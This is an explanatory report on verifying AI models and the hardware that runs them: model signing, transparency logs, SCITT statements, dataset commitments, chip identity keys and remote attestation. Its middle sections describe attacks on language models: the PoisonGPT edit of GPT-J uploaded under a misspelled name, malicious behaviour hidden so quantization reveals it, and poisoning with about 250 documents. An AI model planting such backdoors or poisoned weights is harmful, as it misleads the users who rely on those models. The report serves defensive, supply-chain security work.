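Accounts are fairly easy to steal. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. On a hub that signs every upload automatically, a thief with such a token could get a malicious model signed in the victim's name. A firm can catch such misuse, as well as mistakes by the login provider or Fulcio, by monitoring Rekor for entries under its own accounts.

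The public log rules out split views only if users compare tree heads or rely on witnesses, so Google's statement that the log makes split views impossible is too strong.

CoSAI recommends a "claimant model", in which the user first decides whether to trust an identity and only then checks the signature. If a claim later turns out to be false, the user trusts that identity less. This is sensible, but software cannot decide which identity to trust. The clinic has to learn the firm's signing account from a source it already trusts, and the contract is the obvious place to record it.

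### Which hubs and vendors sign models

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and was the first major hub to do so. It signs with its own long-lived certificate, and its instructions for users do not involve a transparency log. An NVIDIA employee or intruder with access to the signing key could therefore sign a special version for one customer, and no public record would reveal it. Users who follow the instructions also download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service that provides the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both, so it is safer for users to keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit.

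OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and datasets, used a prototype to sign models automatically. Publishers upload models as usual, and Kaggle acts as the login provider, gets the certificate, signs the model and logs the event. But publishers have to trust Kaggle, which could sign an altered model in any user's name. Because every signature goes into Rekor, the user could at least find the entry afterwards.

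None of this measures the share of all models that carry an OMS signature. The figure of under 2% for Hugging Face is for GPG, an older method in which publishers manage their own keys. The Python Package Index, the main repository for Python software, stopped accepting GPG signatures in 2023 because few publishers used them and many of the signatures could not be verified. The designers of OMS hope that automatic signing will prevent the same problems, but a hub can automate only the publisher's part of the work, and users still have to name the signer they expect.

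### SCITT, a standard for any kind of statement

Sigstore is a particular set of services, whereas RFC 9943, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes a more general design that any organisation can implement, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore over SCITT for models partly because SCITT's developers still described it as unsuitable for production. SCITT became an internet standards-track document in June 2026.

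Suppose the firm wants to register a test report on version 2 of its model. It creates a signed statement with roughly these parts:

```
issuer:     https://firm.example
subject:    patient-summariser/version-2
type:       application/json
payload:    the test report, or a digest of it
signature:  made with the firm's private key
```

The firm submits the statement to a transparency service, SCITT's name for the party that runs the log. The service must verify the signature and confirm that the required fields are present. It must also keep a list of trust anchors, such as the root certificates it accepts, and check the issuer against that list. Then it applies its registration policy, a set of further rules that it chooses. A hospital association, for example, might accept only statements from licensed suppliers, or only reports in a certain format.

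The service must record its policy and trust anchors in its own log and apply the most recently recorded version. It must also give auditors enough information to repeat every check, so that they could discover a secret exception made for a favoured supplier.

After these checks, the service adds the statement to the log and issues a receipt. The firm attaches the receipt to the statement to form a transparent statement. The receipt goes into a part of the message that the firm's signature doesn't cover, so adding it doesn't invalidate the signature. The firm can register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts, which helps if the clinic and the auditor trust different services.

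The service does not have to check whether the test report is true, or even read it. SCITT treats the payload as opaque, and the issuer may encrypt it. SCITT also allows a policy that accepts every submission with a valid signature from a recognised issuer. Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation, and a notary who witnesses a signature doesn't vouch for what the document says either. Any further assurance from a receipt depends on the service's policy, so the clinic needs to read that policy.

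A receipt can also mislead when the statement it covers is out of date. If the firm finds a mistake in its report, under the standard it should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. The old statement stays in the log, and its signature and receipt still verify. The firm could therefore register a flattering report in May and a correction in July, then show the clinic only the May report. To find the correction, the clinic has to look up every statement about that subject, and the standard doesn't specify how readers learn of new ones. If the firm files the correction under a different subject, even that search will miss it.

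### The statements an AI system needs

CoSAI divides claims about models into three types: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The signed manifest covers the first type, but the other two need separate statements.

A build record describes how somebody produced an artifact. Many build records use in-toto, a format that ties a claim about files to their digests. OMS also uses in-toto for its manifest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain, including the inputs, the build service and the digest of the result. It also grades builds by how hard their records are to forge. For the firm's fine-tuning, the inputs would be the open-weight model, the hospital notes and the training code. The record is more convincing if a separate build service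 generates and signs it, because the firm's employees then can't simply write what they like in it.

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe AI models. If researchers find a back door in the open-weight model, the clinic can search its bills of materials for every product built on it. The firm's signature shows who wrote the list, but the clinic can't tell whether the firm left something out.

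An evaluation report has to identify the exact weights, test and settings so that others can repeat the evaluation. The auditor has the weights and can run the test again, but the firm might have tried twenty combinations of settings and registered only the best score. It could remove that suspicion by registering its test plan before it starts testing.

Companies often publish smaller versions of their models made by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. This changes every weight file, so the signature on the original no longer applies and another kind of record is necessary. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a signed record containing the digests of the original weights, the quantized weights and the quantization program, plus the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Anyone with both sets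 of weights can recompute the errors. Sharif recommends rejecting models with unusually large errors, because somebody may have tampered with the layers where they occur.

This check can miss malicious behaviour hidden in a quantized model. Sharif cites 2025 research in which attackers hid such behaviour with a success rate of 88.7%. In some attacks of this kind, the attacker prepares the original weights before quantization so that normal rounding brings out the malicious behaviour. The rounding errors then look ordinary, and the quantization record is accurate.

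Sharif's proposal links records of training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each answer in a chain, where each record contains the digest of the one before it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone may submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, submitted this version on 31 March 2026, and it expires on 2 October.

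The draft promises "an unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence", but the chain links documents that may be false. The firm could sign a record of a clean dataset, train on a different dataset, and put the digest of the first record into its record of the weights. The draft's sample record for training data has two fields stating, without evidence, that all 15 million documents are licensed and that screening found no poisoned ones.

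The draft also has providers publish their keys on their own websites and doesn't require a transparency log. A provider could therefore show different customers different chains unless it also had to register the records with a SCITT service.

### Committing to a secret dataset

The firm must not publish the hospital notes, but it can register a digest of them. SCITT allows this for payloads too large or too sensitive to send. Such a digest is a commitment: it fixes the dataset without revealing it. If a regulator later demands the notes, the firm cannot first remove embarrassing records without detection.

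A bare digest is safe only if nobody can guess the data. Suppose a record consists of a known patient number followed by "HIV test positive" or "HIV test negative". Anyone with its digest can hash both versions and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number r:

```
commitment = SHA-256(r ‖ data)
```

The firm keeps r secret and reveals it only to someone allowed to see the data. Without r, an outsider cannot test guesses about the data.

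A single digest for the whole dataset is inconvenient for questions about one record. Sharif suggests a Merkle tree with one leaf per document, so the firm can prove that a document is in the dataset by revealing it and a few hashes. But the draft hashes documents without a random number, and each proof includes the hash of a neighbouring leaf. If the documents are short and predictable, such as medical notes, the recipient could work out the neighbour's contents by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

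Proving that something is absent is harder. An author who suspects that a company trained on her article wants to know that it isn't anywhere in the tree, and in an ordinary log an entry can be in any position. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this by giving every possible record exactly one place:

```
place of record D:    j = SHA-256(VRF(secret key, D))
content of place j:   SHA-256(D, r), with a new random r for each record
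```

A verifiable random function (VRF) has an output that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The output looks random to everyone else, but the holder can prove that it is correct. To answer the author, the company computes the place for her article, proves that the place is correct, and shows that it is empty. She learns nothing about the other records, because she can't work out which places they would occupy. In tests with 100 million entries, the commitment took 96 seconds to compute, and each proof or check took tens of microseconds.

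The proof of absence applies only to the exact bytes of the article. If the company trained on a copy with one comma changed, that copy has a different place, and the company can truthfully prove that the original is missing.

Nobody can judge a dataset's quality from its commitment either. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a language model of any size. Among the 15 million documents in the draft's sample record, that would be one in 60,000. An auditor who could read 10,000 documents at random would have only about a 15% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it.

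Most importantly, a commitment doesn't show that the company trained the model on this dataset. Meiklejohn and colleagues say their proofs are meaningful only if the commitment matches the data the company used. They suggest letting a trusted party such as a regulator examine the training, or using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the company prove that it trained on the committed data without revealing the data. No one has yet shown that such a proof system can work for large models with a reasonable amount of computation. They also suggest training on hardware that can report what it loads. Atlas, a system from Intel's research laboratory, combines such hardware with a log.

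### Would signing have stopped PoisonGPT?

The altered model that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon is a good test of these methods. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used a published technique, Rank-One Model Editing, to change this one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test for toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%.

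Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the company had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it would upload the model.

The tool for signing models did not exist yet. Suppose it had, and that EleutherAI had signed the original. The outcome would have depended on what users checked:

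| Attacker's method | User's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the weights in EleutherAI's own repository | EleutherAI's signature | Rejected, because the digests differ |
| Uploads an unsigned model as "EleuterAI" | Any valid signature | Rejected |
| Uploads as "EleuterAI" and signs with their own account | Any valid signature | Accepted |
| Uploads as "EleuterAI" and signs with their own account | A signature from EleutherAI's known account | Rejected |

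Huynh and Hardouin relied on a misspelled name rather than replacing files in EleutherAI's repository, which Hugging Face's access controls would have prevented. The last two rows therefore matter most. A user who copies the expected signer from the model's own page ends up in the third row, because the attacker wrote that page. The same can happen to a user who looks only for a "signed" badge. OpenSSF says that signing ends the guessing about whether a model comes from Meta or a fake account, but this is true only if users read the signer's name carefully or their software compares it with a stored one.

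The log would not have warned EleutherAI, because EleutherAI's monitor would have searched for its own accounts and the attacker's entry would have been under a different account. A monitor that also searched for similar spellings might have found the entry if the misspelled name appeared in it. Afterwards, the entry would have been evidence of which account signed the altered model.

An honest evaluation report wouldn't have helped much, since it would have shown nearly the same ToxiGen score as the original model. A build record could have helped if users had required one from a build service they trusted. The attackers could then have run the edit on that service, which would have recorded it, or released the model without a record and lost those users.

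Huynh and Hardouin thought the misspelled name was the easier problem to solve, and worried more about edits that benchmarks don't detect. A signature offers little protection when the publisher makes such an edit. If someone at EleutherAI had made the change to GPT-J-6B before the group signed it, users would have found a valid signature from the account they expected.

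## How a chip gets an identity

The signatures described so far identify the accounts or companies that vouch for files. The clinic also wants evidence about the machine that processes its patient notes, which requires the machine to have its own key. Chip makers give each chip a private key, called the device key, and certify the matching public key.

### From the factory to the verifier

Most makers publish little about how they do this. An exception is Caliptra, an open design for a security block that chip companies can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), a consortium for open hardware, sets out roughly these steps:

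1. During manufacture, the chip gets a secret of 512 random bits. Its own random-number generator or a machine in the factory produces them, and the factory burns them into fuses, which it can write only once.
2. The chip derives a key pair from the secret. The private key never leaves the security block.
3. The chip outputs a certificate request containing the public key.
4. The maker's provisioning authority, a certificate authority connected to the production line, signs a certificate for that key. The certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999.
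5. Once the device is in use, a verifier obtains this certificate and those above it. The verifier checks the chain up to the maker's root certificate and confirms that the device can sign with the matching private key.

The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form, and only the block's circuits have the decryption key, so a thief who reads the fuses still needs that key.

The factory is a weak point. A dishonest worker could burn the same secret into several chips, or intercept a chip's certificate request and substitute one containing the worker's own public key. The maker would then certify the worker's key instead of the chip's. Caliptra 1.0 alone did not fully prevent this substitution. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the request, but CHIPS Alliance leaves the factory's operational security out of the specification.

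### The TPM's separate keys

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent built into a processor, found in most PCs and many servers. It has a permanent key, called the endorsement key, which *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) describes as uniquely identifying the TPM. The manufacturer's certificate authority issues a certificate for this key.

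If the TPM signed every report on the machine's software with this key, any two recipients could work out that they were dealing with the same machine. The TPM therefore signs these reports, called quotes, with a separate attestation key, as *Ontologising Trustworthy in the Telecommunications Domain* (2023) explains. The owner can create several such keys and use different ones with different verifiers.

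A verifier needs evidence that the attestation key is inside a genuine TPM, and an intermediary can provide that evidence. The owner sends the intermediary the endorsement certificate and the public attestation key. The intermediary encrypts a random number so that only a TPM holding both the matching endorsement key and the attestation key can recover it. If the intermediary receives the correct number back, it certifies the attestation key. Verifiers see only the new certificate, but the intermediary can still link all the keys to one machine.

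For the TPMs in its network switches, NVIDIA certifies an attestation key at the factory instead of using an intermediary, presumably because a switch in a data centre has little need for anonymity.

### DICE: a new key for each version of the firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, makes the device's keys depend on its firmware. The group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) calls the chip's permanent secret the Unique Device Secret (UDS).

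*The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on repairing hacked devices, describes what happens when a DICE device starts. The hardware computes a digest of the first piece of changeable code, usually a boot loader, and combines it with the UDS using a one-way function. It locks the UDS until the next restart, then hands the result to the boot loader. The boot loader can repeat the procedure for the main firmware:

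```
S1 = HMAC(UDS, digest of boot loader)
S2 = HMAC(S1,  digest of main firmware)
```

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as one of its inputs. Anyone who has one layer's secret (S1) and the next layer's digest can compute the next layer's secret (S2), but nobody can work backwards from S2 to S1. In Caliptra, each layer also derives a key pair from the next layer's secret, signs a certificate containing the new public key and the next layer's digest, and withholds its own secret from the next layer.

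If an intruder replaces the main firmware, the digest changes. The replacement firmware therefore receives a different S2 and a different key pair, and the boot loader puts the new digest in the certificate. The replacement can't sign as the genuine version because it never receives S1.

This protection fails if the intruder exploits a bug in the genuine boot loader while it is running. The digest is still correct, and the intruder can use S1 to compute the secret for any version of the main firmware. Installing a corrected boot loader fixes this because the new boot loader has a different digest and therefore gets a new S1. Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* describes this as re-keying the device.

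Somebody then has to certify the new keys. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes this difficulty for Graphcore's AI accelerator. Graphcore's certificate covers a key that depends on the digest of a changeable boot loader, so updating the boot loader makes the certificate invalid. Graphcore cannot calculate the new key because it doesn't know the device secret, which never leaves the chip. Caliptra avoids this problem by having the maker certify a key that depends only on the permanent secret. The chip then certifies all the later keys itself.

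Caliptra also lets a buyer add up to 32 bytes of randomness to the fuses when a device arrives. The chip mixes these bytes into the keys below the factory key, so a thief who copied the factory secret earlier can't derive the new keys. The buyer records the new identity and then rejects any other identity signed with the factory key. This works only if the thief can't impersonate the device when the buyer registers it.

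### Intel's keys and platform identifiers

Intel's server processors offer two kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolates individual programs, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates whole virtual machines. For both, Intel certifies a provisioning certification key (PCK), which signs a statement that the key that signs quotes was created on genuine hardware.

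The certificate specification from Intel (2020) includes these fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) | A 16-byte identifier that stays the same when the firmware changes |
| FMSPC | The processor's family, model, revision, platform type and custom variant |
| Security version numbers | The security level of the processor's components and of the software that uses the PCK |
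| Platform instance ID | A further identifier, only in certificates for platforms with several processors |

The chain consists of a root certificate valid until the end of 2049, an intermediate certificate valid for about 15 years, and a PCK certificate valid for about seven years.

The PCK depends on both the hardware and the security version numbers, so a security update gives the machine a new PCK. To get the matching certificate, the operator sends the encrypted PPID and the version numbers to Intel's certification service.

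A server with several processors needs a shared identity, which the chip factory can't provide because the server is assembled later. According to Intel, the processors establish common platform keys when the server is first assembled. They encrypt these keys for Intel's registration service and sign the package with their own keys. The service checks that every processor is genuine and in good standing, then certifies the platform.

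### GPUs

A processor's identity does not cover the GPU beside it, which does most of the computation when a model runs, so the processor's TEE has to check the GPU before sending it the clinic's notes. NVIDIA introduced GPUs with a confidential-computing mode in its Hopper generation.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces this check on an H100. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its firmware and its security fuses. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the chain continues through the certificates for the identity key, the provisioning authority and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied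 a false one.

As of June 2026, Intel can check an H100 or the newer B200 together with the processor's TEE in a single procedure (Intel, 2026). However, the GPU's internal workings remain largely secret. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents assign the attestation report to one of the chip's security processors, while an NVIDIA presentation assigns it to another, and they couldn't determine which is right. This secrecy doesn't affect how customers run the check, but it prevents outsiders from fully examining the component that holds the identity key.

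### What the identity covers

Once the clinic verifies the chain, it knows that the maker certified this key for a chip of a certain type. Intel's certificate also includes the security level, while DICE provides the firmware digests.

The certificate doesn't record who owns the chip, and it stays the same if the owner sells the server. It also doesn't show which building or country the chip is in, whether somebody has opened the case and attached a device to the memory, or what model the chip is running and for what purpose. The clinic therefore can't learn from the identity whose machine handles its requests.

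A cloud company knows more about its machines than its customers do. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) mentions checks on whether a device came through the supply chain as expected and is in the right data centre, but customers can see little of this. The company can give customers its machines' serial numbers to compare, but customers then depend on it to report the numbers accurately. Cloud companies depend on others too. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft staff told a meeting at NIST that cloud providers must verify their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone.

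### Withdrawing trust

If somebody extracts a chip's key, the maker can revoke its certificate. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates, each with a date for the next list. A verifier that stores a list may keep accepting a stolen key until it downloads a newer list. The H100 verifier that Gu and colleagues describe instead checks the certificates with an online NVIDIA service each time. It should detect a revocation much sooner, but the check depends on that service being available, and NVIDIA can see which certificates customers check and when. According to *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, in which case its verifier produces a warning.

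Firmware flaws are more common, and revoking every affected chip would be excessive, so Intel uses a process called trusted computing base recovery. It releases corrected firmware with a higher security version number and publishes signed data on which versions are current for each processor type. The verifier compares this data with the numbers in the machine's PCK certificate. A machine with old firmware can't falsely report the new version, because it doesn't have the PCK for that version.

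The verifier may learn of the flaw very late. Intel offers its verification data in an "early" and a "standard" edition, and says the standard edition lags by 12 months. If the early edition first requires a fix in January, a verifier that uses the standard edition can accept unpatched machines until the following January. The delay gives operators time to update, but it also gives attackers a year to exploit a known flaw against customers whose checks still succeed. Fortanix, a security-software company, complained to Intel about this in September 2024. Intel has since begun publishing the numbers that identify successive versions of the data, so a verifier can require a recent one.

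Intel has also made the opposite mistake. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, company moderator Scott_R_Intel admits that, because of an oversight, the early data required a stricter type of update than some machines needed. Operators who had done enough to fix the flaw therefore did not get the best result.

Old processors eventually fail attestation even if nobody has attacked them. Intel stops assessing a product for vulnerabilities when its servicing period ends. After the next recovery event, checking that product against Intel's data no longer gives a positive result.

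Updates can't repair a processor's circuitry or key fuses, which Intel notes can't change after manufacture. If an attacker extracts a secret from the fuses, the maker can only revoke the chip.

### The privacy cost

A PPID stays the same for years and appears in every PCK certificate the machine presents. Two customers of the same data centre could compare certificates and find that they had used the same server. A company that collected enough certificates could estimate how many servers the operator has. On a personal computer, a permanent identifier could let online services track the owner.

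One countermeasure is to put the same key in a whole batch of devices, so that a signature identifies only the batch. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) mentions that earlier Android phones used batched keys. But if a thief extracts the key from one phone, revoking it affects every other phone in the batch.

Intel's older system for SGX, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), gave each processor its own private key, but all the processors in a group shared one public key. A verifier could confirm that a member of the group had signed, but not which one. Intel says it never knew the private keys, because each processor generated its own through a protocol that kept the key hidden.

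Anonymity makes revocation harder, so EPID needed two kinds of revocation list. If Intel obtained a stolen private key, it put the key on one list so that verifiers could recognise signatures made with it. If Intel only suspected that a signature came from a stolen key, it put the signature on the other list, and each processor then had to prove that it had not made that signature. The anonymity may also have been weaker than Intel claimed. Swami's *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* (2017) reported "largely negative" results on this point.

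With EPID, a verifier had to ask an Intel service whether each proof was valid. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* describes how the newer PCK system removes this step by letting the verifier download Intel's certificates occasionally and check proofs itself. The drawback is that the verifier can now recognise the machine. For AI servers this is probably a good trade, since an auditor who wants to count accelerators or return to the same machine needs a stable identifier.

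### Trust in the manufacturer

Whoever controls a maker's certification keys can create identities for devices that do not exist. They can generate a key pair on a laptop, sign a certificate that describes it as belonging to a genuine GPU, and use the private key to sign any measurements they like. A verifier would see a valid certificate chain. An intruder or a dishonest employee could do this, or a government could force the maker to do it.

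The intruder at DigiNotar did much the same with website certificates. Website certificates now carry timestamps from public logs, but Intel's PCK certificate format has no field for them. Logging would also help less for device certificates than for website certificates, because only the chip maker knows which chips it has produced and could recognise a false entry.

Makers can limit the damage from a compromised signing key by dividing signing authority among their factories. For its switches, NVIDIA has a separate provisioning authority for each manufacturing facility, so it could revoke one without affecting the others. However, anyone who obtains a facility's signing key can certify fake devices as genuine until NVIDIA notices. Buyers of its switch systems also can't choose a different authority, because NVIDIA (2026) supports only certificates that lead to its own root for the security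 chips in those systems.

Copies of device secrets are another risk. When an operator registers a multi-processor server, Intel either keeps the platform keys or deletes them after deriving the PCK, depending on the registration method. A flag in the certificate records whether Intel kept them. Someone who stole these keys from Intel might be able to impersonate the server without touching it.

The Trusted Computing Group points out that collusion is less likely when the chip maker and the cloud operator are different companies, but cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes one such chip, which identifies the servers in Google's data centres. A customer who uses such a chip to check Google is relying on Google's own hardware.

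### Open designs

A root of trust is the part of a system that everything else relies on. In a chip, it is the block that holds the device key. If its design is public, outsiders can look for back doors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for states to verify each other's AI training, recommends open roots of trust for this reason, but it does not solve the problem of supply-chain attacks.

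Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, explains that the project publishes its tests and results and that outside firms formally verify the design. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Caliptra now ships in data-centre chips.

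OpenTitan is an open design for a separate security chip. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began producing the chip in February 2025. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale, and expected it to reach Google's data centres later that year. The German institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes its physical security tests of the production chips in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

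MacDonald and colleagues, a team of academics and engineers who had worked on these projects, used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project for bugs. The maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown bugs that matter for security. The team also cites an older bug, in which Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to issue them. The total of 64 somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker has some other capability, such as physical access, and the team did not have to demonstrate attacks on real chips. Still, a bug in the hardware or permanent boot code stays in every chip already made.

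The results are a good argument for open designs, since closed ones probably contain similar bugs that fewer people can look for. But a customer who has read all of Caliptra's source still can't tell whether the chip in the server matches it. The manufacturer also still runs the provisioning authority, which can certify a key that has never been inside a Caliptra block.

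## How a machine reports the software it runs

Once the clinic has checked the device key, it knows who made the chip in the rented server, but not what software will read its patients' notes. It can't rely on the operating system to report this, because a compromised one could return a false list of what is running. The record of what software has loaded has to begin before the operating system starts, and the operating system must not be able to change it.

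### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Code in permanent memory loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts ordinary programs. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the digest to a protected component such as a TPM. The TPM has registers for these digests, and software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement:

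```
new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement)
```

Suppose the rented server loads a boot loader B, a kernel K and the program S that runs the model:

```
R0 = 32 zero bytes
R1 = SHA-256(R0 ‖ SHA-256(B))    permanent code measures B, then starts it
R2 = SHA-256(R1 ‖ SHA-256(K))    B measures K, then starts it
R3 = SHA-256(R2 ‖ SHA-256(S))    K measures S, then starts it
```

Anyone with copies of B, K and S can compute R3 in advance and use it as a reference value.

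If the same three programs start in a different order, the register ends at a different value, because each step hashes the result of the one before. The order matters for security because a diagnostic tool started before the kernel can alter the kernel in memory, while the same tool running under the kernel has only the access the kernel allows.

Suppose an intruder replaces K with K′. The boot loader measures K′ before starting it, so the register moves to a different value, R2′. The intruder then controls the server and can send the TPM any measurements, including the genuine digest of S. But to make the register end at R3, the intruder needs a value x for which SHA-256(R2′ ‖ x) = R3, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the server clears the register, but then the boot loader measures K′ again. A register that combined digests with XOR would not prevent this attack,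 because the intruder could XOR in the digest of K′ a second time to cancel it, then XOR in the digest of K.

No earlier stage measures the permanent code, so the clinic has to trust the code's maker. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; Internet Engineering Task Force RFC 9334) also points out that a TPM collects no measurements itself and depends on the component that sends them. A malicious boot loader can send the digest of a clean kernel and start a different one. But by then the permanent code has recorded the boot loader's own digest.

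A real server makes many more than three measurements, so it also keeps a list of them, called an event log. The verifier repeats the extend operations from the list and checks that the result matches the register's value. The list needs no separate protection, because an altered list would produce a value that doesn't match.

Measured boot starts any program and records exactly which version it was, and the verifier decides whether that version is acceptable. People often confuse it with secure boot, in which each stage starts a program only if it has an accepted signature. Secure boot will start an old version with a known flaw if the signature is valid.

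### Requesting an attestation

RFC 9334 gives names to the parties involved:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The fine-tuning firm |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | A program at the clinic, or an outside service |
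| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The clinic |

A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's chip signs the nonce together with its measurements to produce a quote.
3. The server returns the quote, the certificate chain for the signing key and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the certificate chain, including revocations, and the signature on the quote.
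5. It confirms that the quote contains the nonce it has just sent.
6. It compares the firmware's security version with the maker's current data.
7. It replays the event log and compares the measurements with the reference values.
8. The clinic sends its notes only if every check succeeds.

Without the nonce, the operator could save a quote on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's quote. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but it requires a trustworthy clock, and in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. RFC 9334 describes a third method for large numbers of machines, in which a distributor regularly sends out a new identifier that the machines include in their quotes. Verifiers then don't have to store a separate nonce for each request, but an operator can reuse a quote until the identifier changes.

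The clinic can receive a quote and forward it to an outside verifier, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to a background check. Or the server can get a signed result from the verifier and show it to many customers, which they compare to a passport. With a passport, the clinic needs to trust only one verifier's key and doesn't have to understand every chip maker's format, but it depends on that verifier's policy and on how old the result is.

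*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), a newer standard published as RFC 9711, defines a format for these reports. Each report is a signed set of claims about a device, written in either of two existing web token formats. This makes it easier to write one program that reads reports from different makers, although the program still needs the right reference values for each product.

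Someone also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation has no effect on security if a verifier only records results where nobody checks them.

### Tying the connection to the machine

Every check in the exchange above can succeed while the clinic is connected to the wrong machine. Suppose the operator has one server with the approved software and another whose software copies every note. The clinic connects to the copying server and sends a nonce. The copying server forwards the nonce to the approved server and returns that server's genuine quote to the clinic. The certificates, nonce, firmware and measurements are all correct, so the clinic encrypts its notes for the copying server, which decrypts and stores them.

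To prevent this substitution, the approved software generates a key pair when it starts and puts a digest of the public key in the quote. Intel's and AMD's reports have a 64-byte field for data that the software chooses, which it can fill as follows:

```
report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)
```

The verifier calculates the same value from its own nonce and the public key used by the other end of the encrypted connection. In the attack, the approved server's quote contains the approved server's key. If the copying server presents its own key, the values differ. If it presents the approved server's public key, it can't complete the connection because it doesn't have the private key. It can still relay encrypted traffic, but it can't read it.

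This works only if the private key never leaves the approved software. On an ordinary server with a TPM, the operator could read the key from memory, along with the notes.

### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, several of which share one physical server. The hypervisor, the program that runs them, can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) remove this access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each protected virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts data on its way to memory. The hypervisor, the host's operating system and the operator's staff do not have the key. The processor also detects or blocks attempts to change the virtual machine's memory. The operator can still switch the machine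 off.

Disks and network cards are outside the protected area, so the software inside has to encrypt whatever it sends to them. If the firm forgets to encrypt its disk, the operator can read the notes on it, however good the attestation is.

When the hypervisor creates a virtual machine, Intel's TDX software or AMD's security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory. This often contains only the virtual firmware, which then loads the kernel. TDX has four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend as it loads later stages. AMD's report has a single launch measurement and no such registers, so developers either include digests of the later stages in the initial image or run a virtual TPM inside the protected machine. These measurements exclude the host's operating system and hypervisor, because the designers assume they may be hostile.

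Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that runs many customer programs in containers, which are packages that share one kernel, inside a single protected virtual machine. Because nobody knows at launch which containers will start later, two containers with different programs get the same launch measurement, and a secret meant for one could go to the other. The company had to build a separate way to identify each program. A clinic that checks only the launch measurement of such a system knows which container platform is running, but not which program reads its notes.

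### Adding the GPU

The processor's TEE also needs a protected connection to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's two most recent data-centre GPU generations at the time set this up. After the virtual machine starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it agrees on secret keys with the GPU's firmware. The driver then requests the GPU's attestation report, and programs can use the GPU only after the report passes its checks.

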